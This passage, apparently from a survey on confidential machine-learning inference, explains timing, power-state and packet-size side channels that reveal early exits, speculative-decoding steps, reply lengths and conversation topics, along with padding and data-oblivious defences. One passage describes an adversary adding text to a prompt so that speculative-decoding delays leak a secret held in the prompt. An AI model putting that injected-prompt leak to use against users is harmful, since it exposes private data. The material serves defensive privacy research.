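With a strict threshold, only images of the most typical benign moles exit early, so an early exit is rare but nearly conclusive evidence that the mole is benign. On photographs of faces, where the secret was the person's age group, the observer's overall accuracy did not rise and fall with the threshold in this way. A service therefore cannot know whether a stricter or a looser threshold is safer without measuring the leak.

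### A 24-layer example

Suppose a model has 24 layers of equal cost and exits after layers 8 and 16. Half of the inputs leave at the first exit, 30% at the second, and 20% go through every layer. The average run uses

0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.2 × 24 = 13.6 layers,

which saves 43% of the time. There are three possible outcomes, so a run can reveal at most log2(3) ≈ 1.58 bits. These outcomes are not equally likely, which lowers the limit to 1.49 bits.

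If the program pads every run to 24 layers, it reveals nothing about the exit but loses the whole saving, and the average run takes 1.76 times as long. It could also remove one exit:

| Where runs can end | Average layers | Time saved | Most a run can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16 or 24 | 13.6 | 43% | 1.49 bits |
| 8 or 24 | 16.0 | 33% | 1.00 bit |
| 16 or 24 | 17.6 | 27% | 0.72 bits |
| 24 only | 24.0 | 0% | 0 bits |

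Leaking even a few bits can be serious. A yes-or-no diagnosis is one bit, and if the model exited at layer 8 for every benign mole and at layer 24 for every malignant one, the exit layer would reveal the diagnosis completely. Sending the same input again removes measurement noise but reveals nothing more, because the model exits at the same layer each time.

A language model that chooses an exit for each token reveals more. At 1.49 bits per token, a 200-token reply could reveal up to 297 bits, although the actual amount would be lower because neighbouring tokens are related. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, list one such design, mixture of depths, as vulnerable, but they judged this from the algorithm and did not test it.

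### How a power-saving feature reveals the exit

A common defence is to fill the time after an early exit with instructions that do nothing, so that every run takes the same time. *GATEBLEED* shows why this can fail on recent Intel server processors, which have a matrix unit called AMX inside each core.

The processor turns off parts of AMX when no program is using it, and turning them back on takes time. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles if AMX was just in use. After progressively longer pauses, it takes about 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles, or roughly 10 microseconds. An observer on the same core can time its own multiplication to learn whether the model used AMX recently. A slow multiplication means the model had stopped, even if the program was still executing empty instructions.

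The researchers tested this on two early-exit models:

- The first was a six-layer network for handwritten digits, with an exit after layer 2. Both paths took essentially the same time. The observer identified the path correctly in 99.72% of 20,000 trials.
- The second was a 24-layer transformer with an exit after layer 12. The observer was right every time.

The observer's accuracy depends on how much work the model skips. In the digit network, the observer could separate the two paths almost perfectly when the exit skipped three or four layers, less well when it skipped two, and only weakly when it skipped one.

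Another test used a model with two experts of unequal depth, one with 24 layers and the other with between 10 and 22. The observer always identified which expert ran when the gap was eight layers or more. Its accuracy fell to 96% with a gap of six layers, 82% with four and 69% with three. With a gap of two, it was 46%, no better than guessing.

**Membership in the training data.** Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so those examples tend to exit early. The observer used this to decide whether a sentence was in the training data, without seeing any of the model's output. It was right 81% of the time, recognizing 78% of the training sentences and wrongly flagging 16% of the others. The original paper reports this result for the early-exit transformer, but a 2026 follow-up, also called *GATEBLEED*, attributes it to the two-expert model and calls it an upper bound.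 According to the follow-up, the training set had 784 sentences. A 24-layer model can easily memorize that few, so the difference in confidence would probably be smaller in a model trained on billions.

The researchers observed the AMX wake-up delay inside SGX enclaves, but they describe the attacks on models as running on an ordinary Xeon server and do not mention an enclave. The accuracy figures above therefore come from shared hardware.

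The attack mainly requires running a program on the same core as the model, which the host of a TEE could easily do. The host may not need AMX. If the model runs on the main processor, page faults could reveal the last layer the model read, just as they could reveal which expert it used. If the model runs on a confidential GPU and the main processor decides whether to continue, each exit requires a small transfer that the host can count.

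### Fixing the matrix unit

Keeping AMX always on closes the channel but uses up to 12% more power. Keeping it in the deepest power-saving state makes every multiplication equally slow and adds 35% to the running time. Resetting the unit whenever the processor switches programs adds less than 2% to both power use and running time when there are fewer than ten switches a second, but adds 11.6% to power use and 30% to running time when there are about 1,000 switches a second.

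The reset that the follow-up recommends suits an ordinary cloud server, where the operating system is trusted and customers are not. In a TEE, the host controls the switching and could skip the reset, so the processor or the program inside would have to do it. Lenovo released a firmware update in 2024, but according to the follow-up, it removes only the deepest power-saving stages and leaves the membership attack possible.

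A program can also pad with matrix multiplications instead of empty instructions, so that the unit stays equally busy whichever exit the model takes. In practice, the program runs the remaining layers and discards the result, which eliminates the saving in the 24-layer example.

### How speculative decoding works

Speculative decoding speeds up a reply by using a second, smaller model to guess several tokens ahead:

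1. The small model drafts a few tokens, say five, one after another.
2. The large model checks all five in a single run, which takes much less time than generating them one by one.
3. The program keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the large model rejects. The large model supplies the correct token at that point.
4. The small model starts drafting again from there.

Suppose a user asks the model to count upwards. The small model can do this well, so the large model accepts all five of its proposed tokens and the reply grows by five in one step. If the user asks for random numbers, the large model may reject the first guess, and the reply grows by only one. Each step adds between one and five tokens, so it can reveal up to log2(5) ≈ 2.3 bits about how predictable the text is.

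Speculative decoding can make a model two or more times faster without making its answers worse. Some variants draft without a separate small model, using extra parts of the large model, phrases from earlier in the reply, or text from a database.

### Recognizing topics from the network

Carlini and Nasr measured what someone watching encrypted traffic can learn from these differences. They ran open models with five efficient decoding methods and recorded only when each packet arrived. The observer had to tell whether a user was asking for medical advice or help with programming. After several exchanges, the observer was right between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50% for random guessing.

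They also tested commercial services and found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests at the same speed, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy requests as on hard ones. Using packet sizes as well as times, the observer could tell medical questions from programming questions on the ChatGPT website with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. About half the time, the observer could also identify which of ten languages the reply was in.

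Those models are old, so the figures do not describe current services. Timing profiles can become outdated quickly. An observer using a month-old profile of GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. Profiles of the Claude models worked throughout the month.

An adversary who can add text to a user's prompt may learn more, even without seeing the reply. Carlini and Nasr put a secret number in the prompt and added a yes-or-no question about its first digit. They worded the question so that the small model always answered "no", while the large model usually answered correctly. When the large model's answer was "yes", it rejected the small model's "no", which delayed the next token. With a large model of 7 billion parameters, the delay revealed the answer 97% of the time. This matters for applications that combine private data with text from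 strangers, such as an assistant that reads incoming email.

### Recognizing questions from tokens per step

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) used the number of tokens in each step instead of the time. An observer can estimate this number from packet sizes when the server sends all the tokens from a step together. In the main test, the observer knew a list of 50 medical questions and had to identify which one a user had asked.

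| Method | Where the draft comes from | Accuracy, temperature 0.3 | Accuracy, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A database of text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Phrases the model generated earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. More randomness makes replies to the same question differ, so their patterns are harder to match. REST is the exception because its draft tokens closely follow the database.

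The EAGLE result came from a vLLM server running Llama 3 8B more than 1,500 miles from the user. On the same server, an observer who used only packet timing was right 14.4% of the time, or 6.4% under simulated heavy load. Over a long, busy connection, timing is therefore a much weaker signal than packet size. The host of a TEE is next to the machine, so network noise would not affect its timing measurements.

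The observer also did much better when it knew the exact list of questions. When users rephrased them, its accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST and about 20% for BiLD and LADE. These results show that an observer can recognize expected questions, and sometimes the subject of unexpected ones, but not that it can reconstruct arbitrary text.

REST also leaks the contents of its database, because tokens that arrive together must be in it. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences by prompting the model for three hours and noting which tokens arrived together. If the database contains other customers' conversations, any customer could recover parts of them. The simplest fix is to fill the database only with public text.

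None of these experiments ran inside a TEE. The evidence has not changed much since then. *Speedbumps* (2026), a study of attacks that slow down speculative decoding, still relies on these two papers to describe the privacy risk.

### Why encryption and isolation do not help

The observers in these experiments did not need to read the encrypted data. An encrypted reply that needs 8 layers of computation leaves the server earlier than one that needs 24. Isolation does not hide this timing from the host, because the host delivers the reply. Isolation also does not separate the matrix unit's power state, which programs share when they take turns on a core.

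### Comparing the defences

The next table shows three defences applied to the 24-layer model. "Wait" is the average time until the user gets an answer, measured in layers. The batch has eight requests, and the program runs all of them until the last one is ready to exit.

| Defence | Wait | Work per request | Network observer learns | Host learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 13.6 | The exit | The exit |
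| Release every answer at a fixed time | 24.0 | 13.6 | Nothing | The exit |
| Batches of eight | 22.6 | 22.6 | The latest exit in the batch | The latest exit in the batch |
| Early exit turned off | 24.0 | 24.0 | Nothing | Nothing |

**Fixed release times** preserve the savings in computation, because the processor can start another request while the finished answer waits. But the host can still see when the work stops, as with the delayed replies proposed for skipped zeros.

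For streamed replies, Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at a fixed interval. If no token is ready, the server sends an empty message, and if several are ready, the extra ones wait. From delays they measured on GPT-4o, they calculated that an interval of 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase traffic by 50% to 300%. An interval of 80 milliseconds would increase traffic by less than 10% and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. Most chat services could tolerate this overhead, but the defense works only if the empty messages are the same size as the real ones.

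Wei and colleagues tested padding against their own attack. When they padded every packet to 1,024 bytes, the observer could only guess. They report that this takes 230 times as much data, but that figure counts only the text itself, and a kilobyte per step is little for most connections. When they instead added up to 48 random bytes, the observer still recognized 27% of the questions with REST. Sending tokens only once every 20 steps cut the observer's accuracy from 100% to 52% for REST and from 65% to 9% for LADE, but it makes the text appear in bursts.

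Batching hides individual exits but loses most of the computation that early exit would save. If each request has an 80% chance of being ready by layer 16, the chance that all eight in a batch are ready is 0.8^8, or 17%, so most batches run to the end. Whether the batch exits early then reveals at most 0.68 bits about the whole batch. Dropping requests as they finish would save more computation but let the host see the batch shrink. As with expert routing, batching gives little protection if the host can fill the other seven places with its own easy requests.

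**Turning the feature off** is the only one of the three that hides the exit from the host completely. For speculative decoding, this can double the time a reply takes. Padding the number of steps instead does not avoid the slowdown. If a service pads replies to 256 tokens and each step adds one to five, a reply needs between 52 and 256 steps. Hiding the difference means always running 256 steps, which is slower than ordinary decoding because the small model also runs. The service could round the number of steps up to either 128 or 256 and declare the rounded number public, which would reveal at most one bit per reply.

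Operators can get some of the speedup from methods that save the same amount of work on every input. Carlini and Nasr list three that do not make running time depend on the text: training a smaller model to imitate the large one, storing numbers with fewer bits, and arranging attention to use memory more efficiently.

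## Input and output length

Most data-oblivious designs treat length as public. Kato and colleagues' definition does so, as do ORAM and OTRO, the oblivious tokenizer. Lee and colleagues say that any practical ORAM leaves a prompt's length in bytes visible, and they handle length separately by grouping requests into a few set sizes.

Hiding length completely takes a lot of computation, because a service has to do as much work for every request as for the longest one it accepts. If the limit is 8,192 tokens, a 300-token prompt has to be padded to about 27 times its length.

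Making length public can reveal a lot to an observer who knows, for example, that refusals are short, even though an exact length between 1 and 8,192 tokens carries at most 13 bits, less than a single token can. Services that stream their replies reveal much more than a single length, because each piece of the reply has its own size and arrival time.

### Where length shows

| Signal | What it depends on | Who can observe it |
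|---|---|---|
| Prefill time | Prompt length | Host; network observer, from the wait for the first token |
| Growth of the key-value cache | Prompt and reply length | Host, if the cache is in main memory |
| Decoding steps | Reply length | Host; network observer, if the reply is streamed |
| Transfers to and from the GPU | Prompt and reply length | Host |
| Size of encrypted messages | Length of the text in bytes | Host and network observer |
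| Streamed packets | Size and time of each piece of the reply | Host and network observer |

The key-value cache grows by a fixed amount per token. If a model has 32 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers in each, every token adds

32 × 2,048 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

or 32 pages. A host that sees 3,200 new pages in use can infer that the model has processed about 100 tokens.

Encrypted messages reveal their length because TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, preserves it:

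size of encrypted message = size of text + constant.

Some ciphers round the size up to a multiple of 16 bytes, but the ones that most websites use today do not.

When a service streams its reply, this formula applies to every piece. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that DeepSeek's chat website sent each token in its own packet with 102 bytes of fixed data, so a 107-byte packet held a five-character token. DeepSeek's programming interface (API) put one to three tokens in a packet, with 264 bytes of fixed data per token, so an 804-byte packet held three tokens totaling 12 characters.

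### What the number of output tokens reveals

A service can send the whole reply at once instead of in separate packets, but the total time still reveals roughly how many tokens the model generated. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) measured this on ordinary hardware and over the network, not in a TEE. The correlation between token count and running time was at least 0.987 for four open models but only 0.37 for GPT-4o. The lower figure for GPT-4o is probably due to varying load and optimizations such as speculative decoding.

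The token count can reveal which language a user is translating into, because tokenizers split some languages into more pieces than others. An observer compared the reply's size in bytes with its number of tokens and with the size of the request. For Tower, a translation model that supports ten languages, the observer's guesses were right 82.5% of the time after 50 requests from the same user. Guesses of Chinese, Russian and Korean were always right. When the observer had to estimate the token count from response times, with the user in Ohio and the server in Oregon, 83.2% of guesses were right, so not having the exact count did not reduce accuracy.

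The length of a model's explanation can also reveal its answer. Some applications ask a model to put a text into one of two classes and explain why, and the explanation is often longer for one class. With the open model Gemma 2 9B, an observer who knew the token count guessed the class correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rose to about 79% when the operator's prompt included examples that exaggerated the difference in length. An observer who timed GPT-4o over the internet, also with exaggerated examples, was right 74.7% of the time. In all these tests, the observer knew the task and had used the same application to learn its typical lengths.

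Asking the model for a fixed length is not a reliable defence. When Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie asked for 60-word explanations, the observer's success fell from 88.2% to 61.9% with GPT-4o but rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%, with Gemma. They also calculated the effect of making every translation take as long as one into the language that needs the most tokens. This would add 93% to Tower's average running time, but only about 13% to that of two models whose tokenizers treat languages more equally.

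### Recognizing topics in encrypted traffic

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether someone watching a user's encrypted connection could tell if a conversation was about whether money laundering is legal. They wrote 100 versions of this question, sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and times of the packets in the replies. None of the versions used for testing appeared in the training data.

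The classifiers' scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect classifier scores 100% and guessing scores about 50%. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The paper's text gives this threshold as 98%, but its results show only 12 models above that. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes usually mattered most. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64.3%.

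Someone monitoring a whole network would look for rare conversations, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated the results if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. They projected that an observer could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 models, and half of them for eight models.

These projections rest on very little data. Several models drop from 100% precision to exactly 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm in a test with about 2,340 unrelated questions would produce this figure:

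0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 10.5%.

A score of 100% therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms among a few thousand questions, which is too few to show how it would perform on millions of conversations. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating. Although there is strong evidence that the traffic reveals the topic, the evidence that mass surveillance would produce no false alarms is weak.

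They tested three defences, with these results for GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each piece of text | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens per packet | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

McDonald and Bar Or measured random padding on a live service and simulated token batching and packet injection on recorded traffic. Batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. Injecting packets cut the score based on sizes alone for Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1%, but typically doubles or triples the traffic.

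Some services already sent tokens in batches, but this didn't reliably protect them. The attack scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 83.5% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55. Batching hides the size of individual tokens, but the pattern of larger packets still reveals information.

*Whisper Leak* tested one topic and single questions. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) was broader, with 60,000 exchanges on ten open models. An observer identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as a summary or a piece of code, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. But there were only ten different prompts of each kind, so the observer's classifier may partly have learned to recognize particular prompts. The observer also identified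 the model with 97.7% accuracy. When several AI agents worked together, it identified their kind of task, out of ten, with up to 90.7% accuracy.

### Recovering whole conversations

Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried to recover the text itself from services that already had some protection. They first tested whether packet sizes and groupings revealed which of ten medical or legal topics a conversation was about:

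| Connection | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's website, one token per packet | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API, one to three tokens per packet | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's API, about two tokens per packet | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Chat app built on GPT-4o, one token per packet | 92.0% | 89.2% |

The last two rows are for the same model. The API groups tokens, but the app separates them before sending them to its users. Someone on the user's network sees only the app's packets, so the API's grouping gives no protection. Padding also gives no protection if the app removes it and does not replace it. A service should therefore apply its defence on the last connection to the user.

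*NetEcho* recovers text by finding earlier conversations with similar traffic and having a language model write a reply that fits both those examples and the observed lengths. Another model then guesses the prompt. Zhang, Wu and colleagues recovered about 95% of the conversations, counting an attempt as a success if the recovered conversation was at least 50% similar to the real one.

That threshold is easy to reach. Before any reconstruction, the earlier conversations that *NetEcho* used as examples were about 69% similar to the medical conversations and 52% similar to the legal ones, averaged over the paper's three similarity measures. Character-by-character similarity for recovered replies ranged from 33% to 94%. For GPT-4o's API, it was 47% on medical replies and 49% on legal ones. *NetEcho* can therefore recover the gist of a conversation in a familiar format, and sometimes nearly the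 exact reply, but the 95% figure does not mean it usually recovers the exact text.

### What the host can add

*Whisper Leak* and *NetEcho* both rely on network traffic, and neither ran a model inside a TEE. A TEE's host sees the same packet sizes and times, and it can also watch memory use grow and time the decoding steps directly.

If the program in the TEE pads each packet before encrypting it, neither the host nor a network observer learns the size of the tokens. But the host may still see how many tokens the model produces in each step. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried to identify topics from this count alone. They were right about 11% of the time for GPT-4o, which is no better than guessing. For DeepSeek's API, which can produce several tokens per step, they were right 73% of the time on medical topics and 54% on legal ones. A service that can produce several tokens per step therefore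 has to hide this count as well as the packet sizes.

### How to pad a request

A service that wants to hide exact lengths from the host can proceed as follows:

1. Publish a short list of allowed sizes.
2. Have the user's device pad each message to an allowed size before encrypting it. If the server did the padding, the host would already have seen the true size.
3. Inside the TEE, pad the list of tokens to an allowed number. Attention gives the dummy tokens zero weight but still reads them.
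4. When the reply ends, keep generating dummy tokens until the total reaches an allowed size.
5. Send every token, real or dummy, in a packet of the same size and at a fixed interval.
6. Have the user's device discard the dummies.

The program does not need to know the reply's length in advance. With sizes of 256 and 512 tokens, it keeps generating to token 256 if the reply ends at token 230, and to token 512 if the reply is unfinished at token 256.

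Padding the packets adds little overhead. The longest token in Llama 3.2's vocabulary is 128 bytes long, so 512 tokens padded to that size take up only 64 KB. The extra computation in steps 3 and 4 adds far more overhead.

If the server stops generating dummies when the user sends another message or closes the page, the host learns roughly when the real reply ended, which undoes the protection. Billing records that list true token counts must also stay secret.

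### Choosing the sizes

A common choice is to round lengths up to the next power of two. For lengths from 1 to 8,192 tokens, the allowed sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 8,192. That makes 14 sizes, or buckets, so the size of a request reveals at most

log2(14) ≈ 3.8 bits.

If the service rounds the prompt and reply lengths separately, there are 14 × 14 = 196 combinations, which can reveal up to 7.6 bits.

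If all lengths in the bucket from 4,097 to 8,192 tokens are equally common, the average is about 6,144, and padding raises it to 8,192. That is 8,192 / 6,144 ≈ 1.33 times as many tokens, or 33% extra. The ratio is about the same for every bucket except the smallest. The worst case is a length just above a boundary, such as 4,097, which nearly doubles.

| Rule | Possible sizes | Most a size can reveal | 300 tokens become | 4,200 tokens become |
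|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 8,192 | 13 bits | 300 | 4,200 |
| Multiples of 256 | 32 | 5 bits | 512 | 4,352 |
| Powers of two | 14 | 3.8 bits | 512 | 8,192 |
| Powers of two, from 256 | 6 | 2.6 bits | 512 | 8,192 |
| Always the maximum | 1 | 0 bits | 8,192 | 8,192 |

Padding to multiples of 256 wastes little computation on long requests but reveals more about their length. With powers of two, starting at 256 adds little computation in absolute terms and hides the difference between very short messages, such as "yes" and a one-line question. Padding to the maximum hides the length completely, but it is practical only if the maximum is low or most requests are close to it. An application that gives a yes-or-no answer with a short explanation could limit its output to 128 tokens and pad every answer to that length.

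### Why attention makes padding more expensive

The cost of dense layers grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the cost of attention grows faster. Each token attends to itself and all earlier ones, so a prompt of n tokens requires

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

comparisons. Doubling the length roughly quadruples this number.

Padding a 300-token prompt to 512 therefore takes 1.7 times as many tokens but 2.9 times as many attention comparisons. Padding it to 8,192 takes 27 times as many tokens and 743 times as many comparisons. If lengths are spread evenly within each bucket, rounding up to powers of two adds an average of 33% to the tokens and about 71% to the comparisons.

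How much padding increases total running time depends on the model. Dense layers usually take most of the time for short prompts, so the slowdown is close to the increase in tokens. For longer prompts, the slowdown approaches the increase in attention comparisons. Padding the prompt also slows each step of the reply, because attention reads the dummy positions at every step.

### Why repeated requests add up

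The limit of 3.8 bits applies to one request. Ten requests could reveal up to 38 bits, or fewer if their lengths are related. In the translation experiment, the observer identified the language 48.0% of the time from one request, 66.3% from ten and 82.5% from 50.

Chat applications often resend the whole conversation with each new message, so an observer can compare prompt lengths to work out how much each exchange added. If successive prompts have 300, 650 and 900 tokens, the exchanges added 350 and 250 tokens. If the service pads prompts to powers of two, the observer sees 512, 1,024 and 1,024, and learns only when the conversation crosses a boundary. Padding every prompt in a session to one large size could reduce the leak further, but the service would have to do more dummy work.

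Rounding also hides a message's length better than random padding when a user sends the same message repeatedly. If a service adds between 0 and 100 random characters each time, an observer can closely estimate the true size from the smallest one it sees. Rounding gives the message the same size every time, so repeats reveal nothing new about its length.

### What providers have deployed

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes an early use of padding in streamed replies. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University had told Cloudflare that the size of encrypted packets could reveal what an AI assistant was writing. Cloudflare responded in 2024 by adding a string of random length to each streamed token.

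After McDonald and Bar Or contacted providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. According to *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post about the research, OpenAI and Microsoft Azure add random text in a field called "obfuscation", and Mistral uses a similar field called "p".

OpenAI's protection is on by default, but developers can turn it off. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of programming documentation, suggests turning it off to save bandwidth if developers trust the network between their application and OpenAI. The option still appears in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, an API reference that names GPT-6 Astra as an example model. A service that does not trust its host should leave the protection on.

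Microsoft judged that Azure's padding makes the attack no longer a practical risk. The measured score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, so this judgement depends on how rare the target topic is. In the main *Whisper Leak* results, which predate the fixes, GPT-4o mini on Azure had a similar score of 93.4%. An observer trying to find 10% of the target conversations among 10,000 times as many others would have had a precision of only 2.3%, so most alarms would have been false. But if there were only ten times as many others, as there might be among a group of suspects, the same error rates would give a precision of about 96%. Random padding may therefore be enough against mass surveillance but fail to protect someone the observer already suspects.

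Zhang, Wu and colleagues found the strongest deployed defence on the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, which combine tokens and pad the packets to several thousand bytes. Of their seven kinds of deployment, only these websites had full protection, and the researchers did not attack them. They rated APIs as much weaker and wrote that only Cloudflare claimed to pad API replies, which conflicts with Microsoft's account of OpenAI's fix. They also reconstructed some of their data from the plain text of API replies, which would leave out any padding. Their results for GPT-4o's API may therefore not apply to a connection with obfuscation turned on.

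They also simulated stronger defences. They report that adding up to 20% dummy packets lowered the accuracy of topic recognition by only about 2% on average. At 20%, accuracy on medical topics fell from 91.6% to 30.0% for a chat app on the vLLM server, but accuracy did not fall in four of the six test cases. Adding as many dummy packets as real ones lowered accuracy in all six cases, to between 12% and 39%, where guessing would give 10%.

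Microsoft also advises worried users to choose services that do not stream. Turning off streaming hides the size of individual tokens, but the total size and response time remain visible, and *Time Will Tell* used those signals.

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that a system that puts efficiency first cannot eliminate leakage, and that sending data at a constant rate is impractical because it needs over 100% more bandwidth. For text, the extra bandwidth is manageable. None of the deployed defences described here is claimed to hide the number of decoding steps from the host. Hiding it would require dummy computation.

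## Data-oblivious training, retrieval and video analysis, and hardware support for them

An application leaks if any of its steps does. A video service, for example, decodes a stream, finds moving objects, crops them and sends them to a neural network on a GPU. Even if each step is oblivious, the number of objects sent to the GPU can reveal that somebody has come home. Several research groups have built whole applications designed to prevent such leaks. Their overheads range from a few per cent to more than a hundredfold, depending mostly on how regular the original computation was.

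### Three basic operations

In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors*, Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues (2016) adapted five machine learning methods to run obliviously inside SGX. They relied on oblivious assignment, array access and sorting, three operations that later systems also use.

Oblivious assignment replaces a branch with a conditional move. Oblivious array access normally scans the whole array, but if the host sees only which cache lines are read, reading one entry per line is enough. Suppose the program looks up entry 37 in an array of 1,000 four-byte numbers. Each line holds 16 numbers, so entry 37 is in line 2 at position 5, counting from zero. The program reads position 5 in all 63 lines and keeps the value from line 2. This takes 63 reads instead of 1,000, and the host sees the same lines read whichever entry the program looks up.

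Oblivious sorting compares fixed pairs of places in a fixed order. For each pair, the program reads both values and writes both back, swapped or not, using conditional moves. The bitonic network, a common design, sorts four numbers in six comparisons:

| Places compared | Smaller number goes | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 7, 3, 9, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | First | 3, 7, 9, 1 |
| 3 and 4 | Second | 3, 7, 9, 1 |
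| 1 and 3 | First | 3, 7, 9, 1 |
| 2 and 4 | First | 3, 1, 9, 7 |
| 1 and 2 | First | 1, 3, 9, 7 |
| 3 and 4 | First | 1, 3, 7, 9 |

An already sorted list would go through the same six comparisons. An ordinary sorting program might finish early on such a list, or choose its next comparison based on the result of the last one, and either would reveal something about the numbers.

For n numbers, where n is a power of two, the network needs

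(n/4) × log₂ n × (log₂ n + 1)

comparisons. That is 28,160 for 1,024 numbers and about 110 million for a million, roughly three and five times as many as an efficient ordinary sort. As with the sparse updates in federated learning, sorting can also bring related records together and move dummies to the end of a list.

### Why some methods cost more than others

Ohrimenko and colleagues compared their programs with versions that processed unencrypted data outside SGX. Each figure is the protected program's running time divided by that of the unprotected version.

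| Method | Inside SGX | Inside SGX and oblivious |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| k-means clustering | 1.91 | 2.99 |
| Decision trees | 1.22 | 31.1 |
| Matrix factorization | 1.07 | 115 |

Making the neural network data-oblivious added almost no overhead because dense layers already read every weight in a fixed order. Only small parts, such as the activation functions, needed changes.

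A support vector machine learns a boundary between two classes. Training adjusts the boundary only when an example falls on the wrong side of it or too close to it. The oblivious version always computes the adjustment and uses a conditional move to replace it with zero when none is needed. This adds little work because checking the example already involves all its features.

k-means sorts data points into k groups. It measures the distance from each point to the centre of every group, then adds the point to the running total of the nearest one. The first step has a fixed trace, but the second reveals the group. The oblivious version updates all k totals and adds zero to all but one. Obliviousness made the program about 1.6 times slower, which is less than SGX itself did.

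Decision trees cost much more, because an ordinary program reads only a tiny part of the tree. Suppose a medical tree asks three yes-or-no questions in a row. It has one possible first question, two second questions, four third questions and eight answers. An ordinary program reads one entry from each level, or four in total, and the addresses reveal the patient's answers. An oblivious program scans each level and keeps the entry it needs:

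1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 reads.

A data-oblivious program also has to hide which fact about the patient each question uses. If the record has 20 facts, the program scans all 20 for each question, so three questions take 60 reads instead of three. The gap widens quickly with depth, since a full tree with ten levels of questions has 2,047 entries, and an ordinary program reads only 11 of them.

Matrix factorization predicts, for example, how a person would rate a film. It learns a vector for each person and each film, and each known rating updates the vectors for its person and film. Ordinary training looks up those two vectors directly, which would reveal who rated what. The oblivious version instead uses sorting to bring ratings together with the vectors they need. The test data had about 100,000 ratings, and a single bitonic sort of 131,072 entries (the next power of two) takes about 10 million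 comparisons.

The overhead therefore depends on how much work the ordinary program avoids by using secret data to choose what to access. Dense methods avoid none, so making them data-oblivious adds little overhead.

### Video analysis across a processor and a GPU

*Visor* (Poddar, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2020) is an oblivious service that finds and identifies objects in security and traffic video. It runs the early steps on the CPU inside SGX and the neural network on a GPU protected by Graviton, a research design for a GPU TEE.

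To show what an unprotected service would reveal, the researchers recorded which cache lines OpenCV, a popular vision library, accessed while it drew boxes around moving objects. The trace came from a simulated observer, not from a running enclave. They recovered the shape and position of every object in the frame from this trace. Such shapes could show when a house is occupied or whether a visitor to a clinic uses a wheelchair.

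Visor hides the neural network's weights, the video's images, and the number, size and position of the objects in them. Its algorithms, the video format and the network's architecture are public. Several upper limits are also public, such as the maximum number of objects in a frame and the maximum object size. Operators can choose these limits based on a sample of the video.

The researchers gave each step its own solution. The timings below come from tests outside enclaves.

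| Step | What an ordinary version can reveal | What Visor does | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | How much detail each part of the picture has | Pads the data and sorts the decoded values | About 140 ms a frame instead of 4 to 5 ms |
| Background removal | Which pixels keep changing | Does the same four updates for every pixel | 1.8 times |
| Finding objects | Their outlines | Scans the whole frame and labels connected pixels | A few milliseconds instead of under one |
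| Cropping | Position and size | Moves a fixed-size window over the frame | 0.8 ms for a 128 × 128 object |
| Tracking | Corners of objects | Always processes the same number of features | Under 2 times |
| Neural network | Active neurons | Uses an instruction that returns the larger value | None |

Decoding has the largest overhead. Compressed frames vary in size with their content, so the camera has to pad them before sending. Padding and sorting a whole frame took about 850 milliseconds. Poddar and colleagues cut this to 140 milliseconds by padding each row of blocks separately, because several short sorts take less work than one long one. This change also increased the frame size from about 95 kB to 140 kB. Decoding is faster at lower resolutions and bitrates, which are often good enough for recognizing objects.

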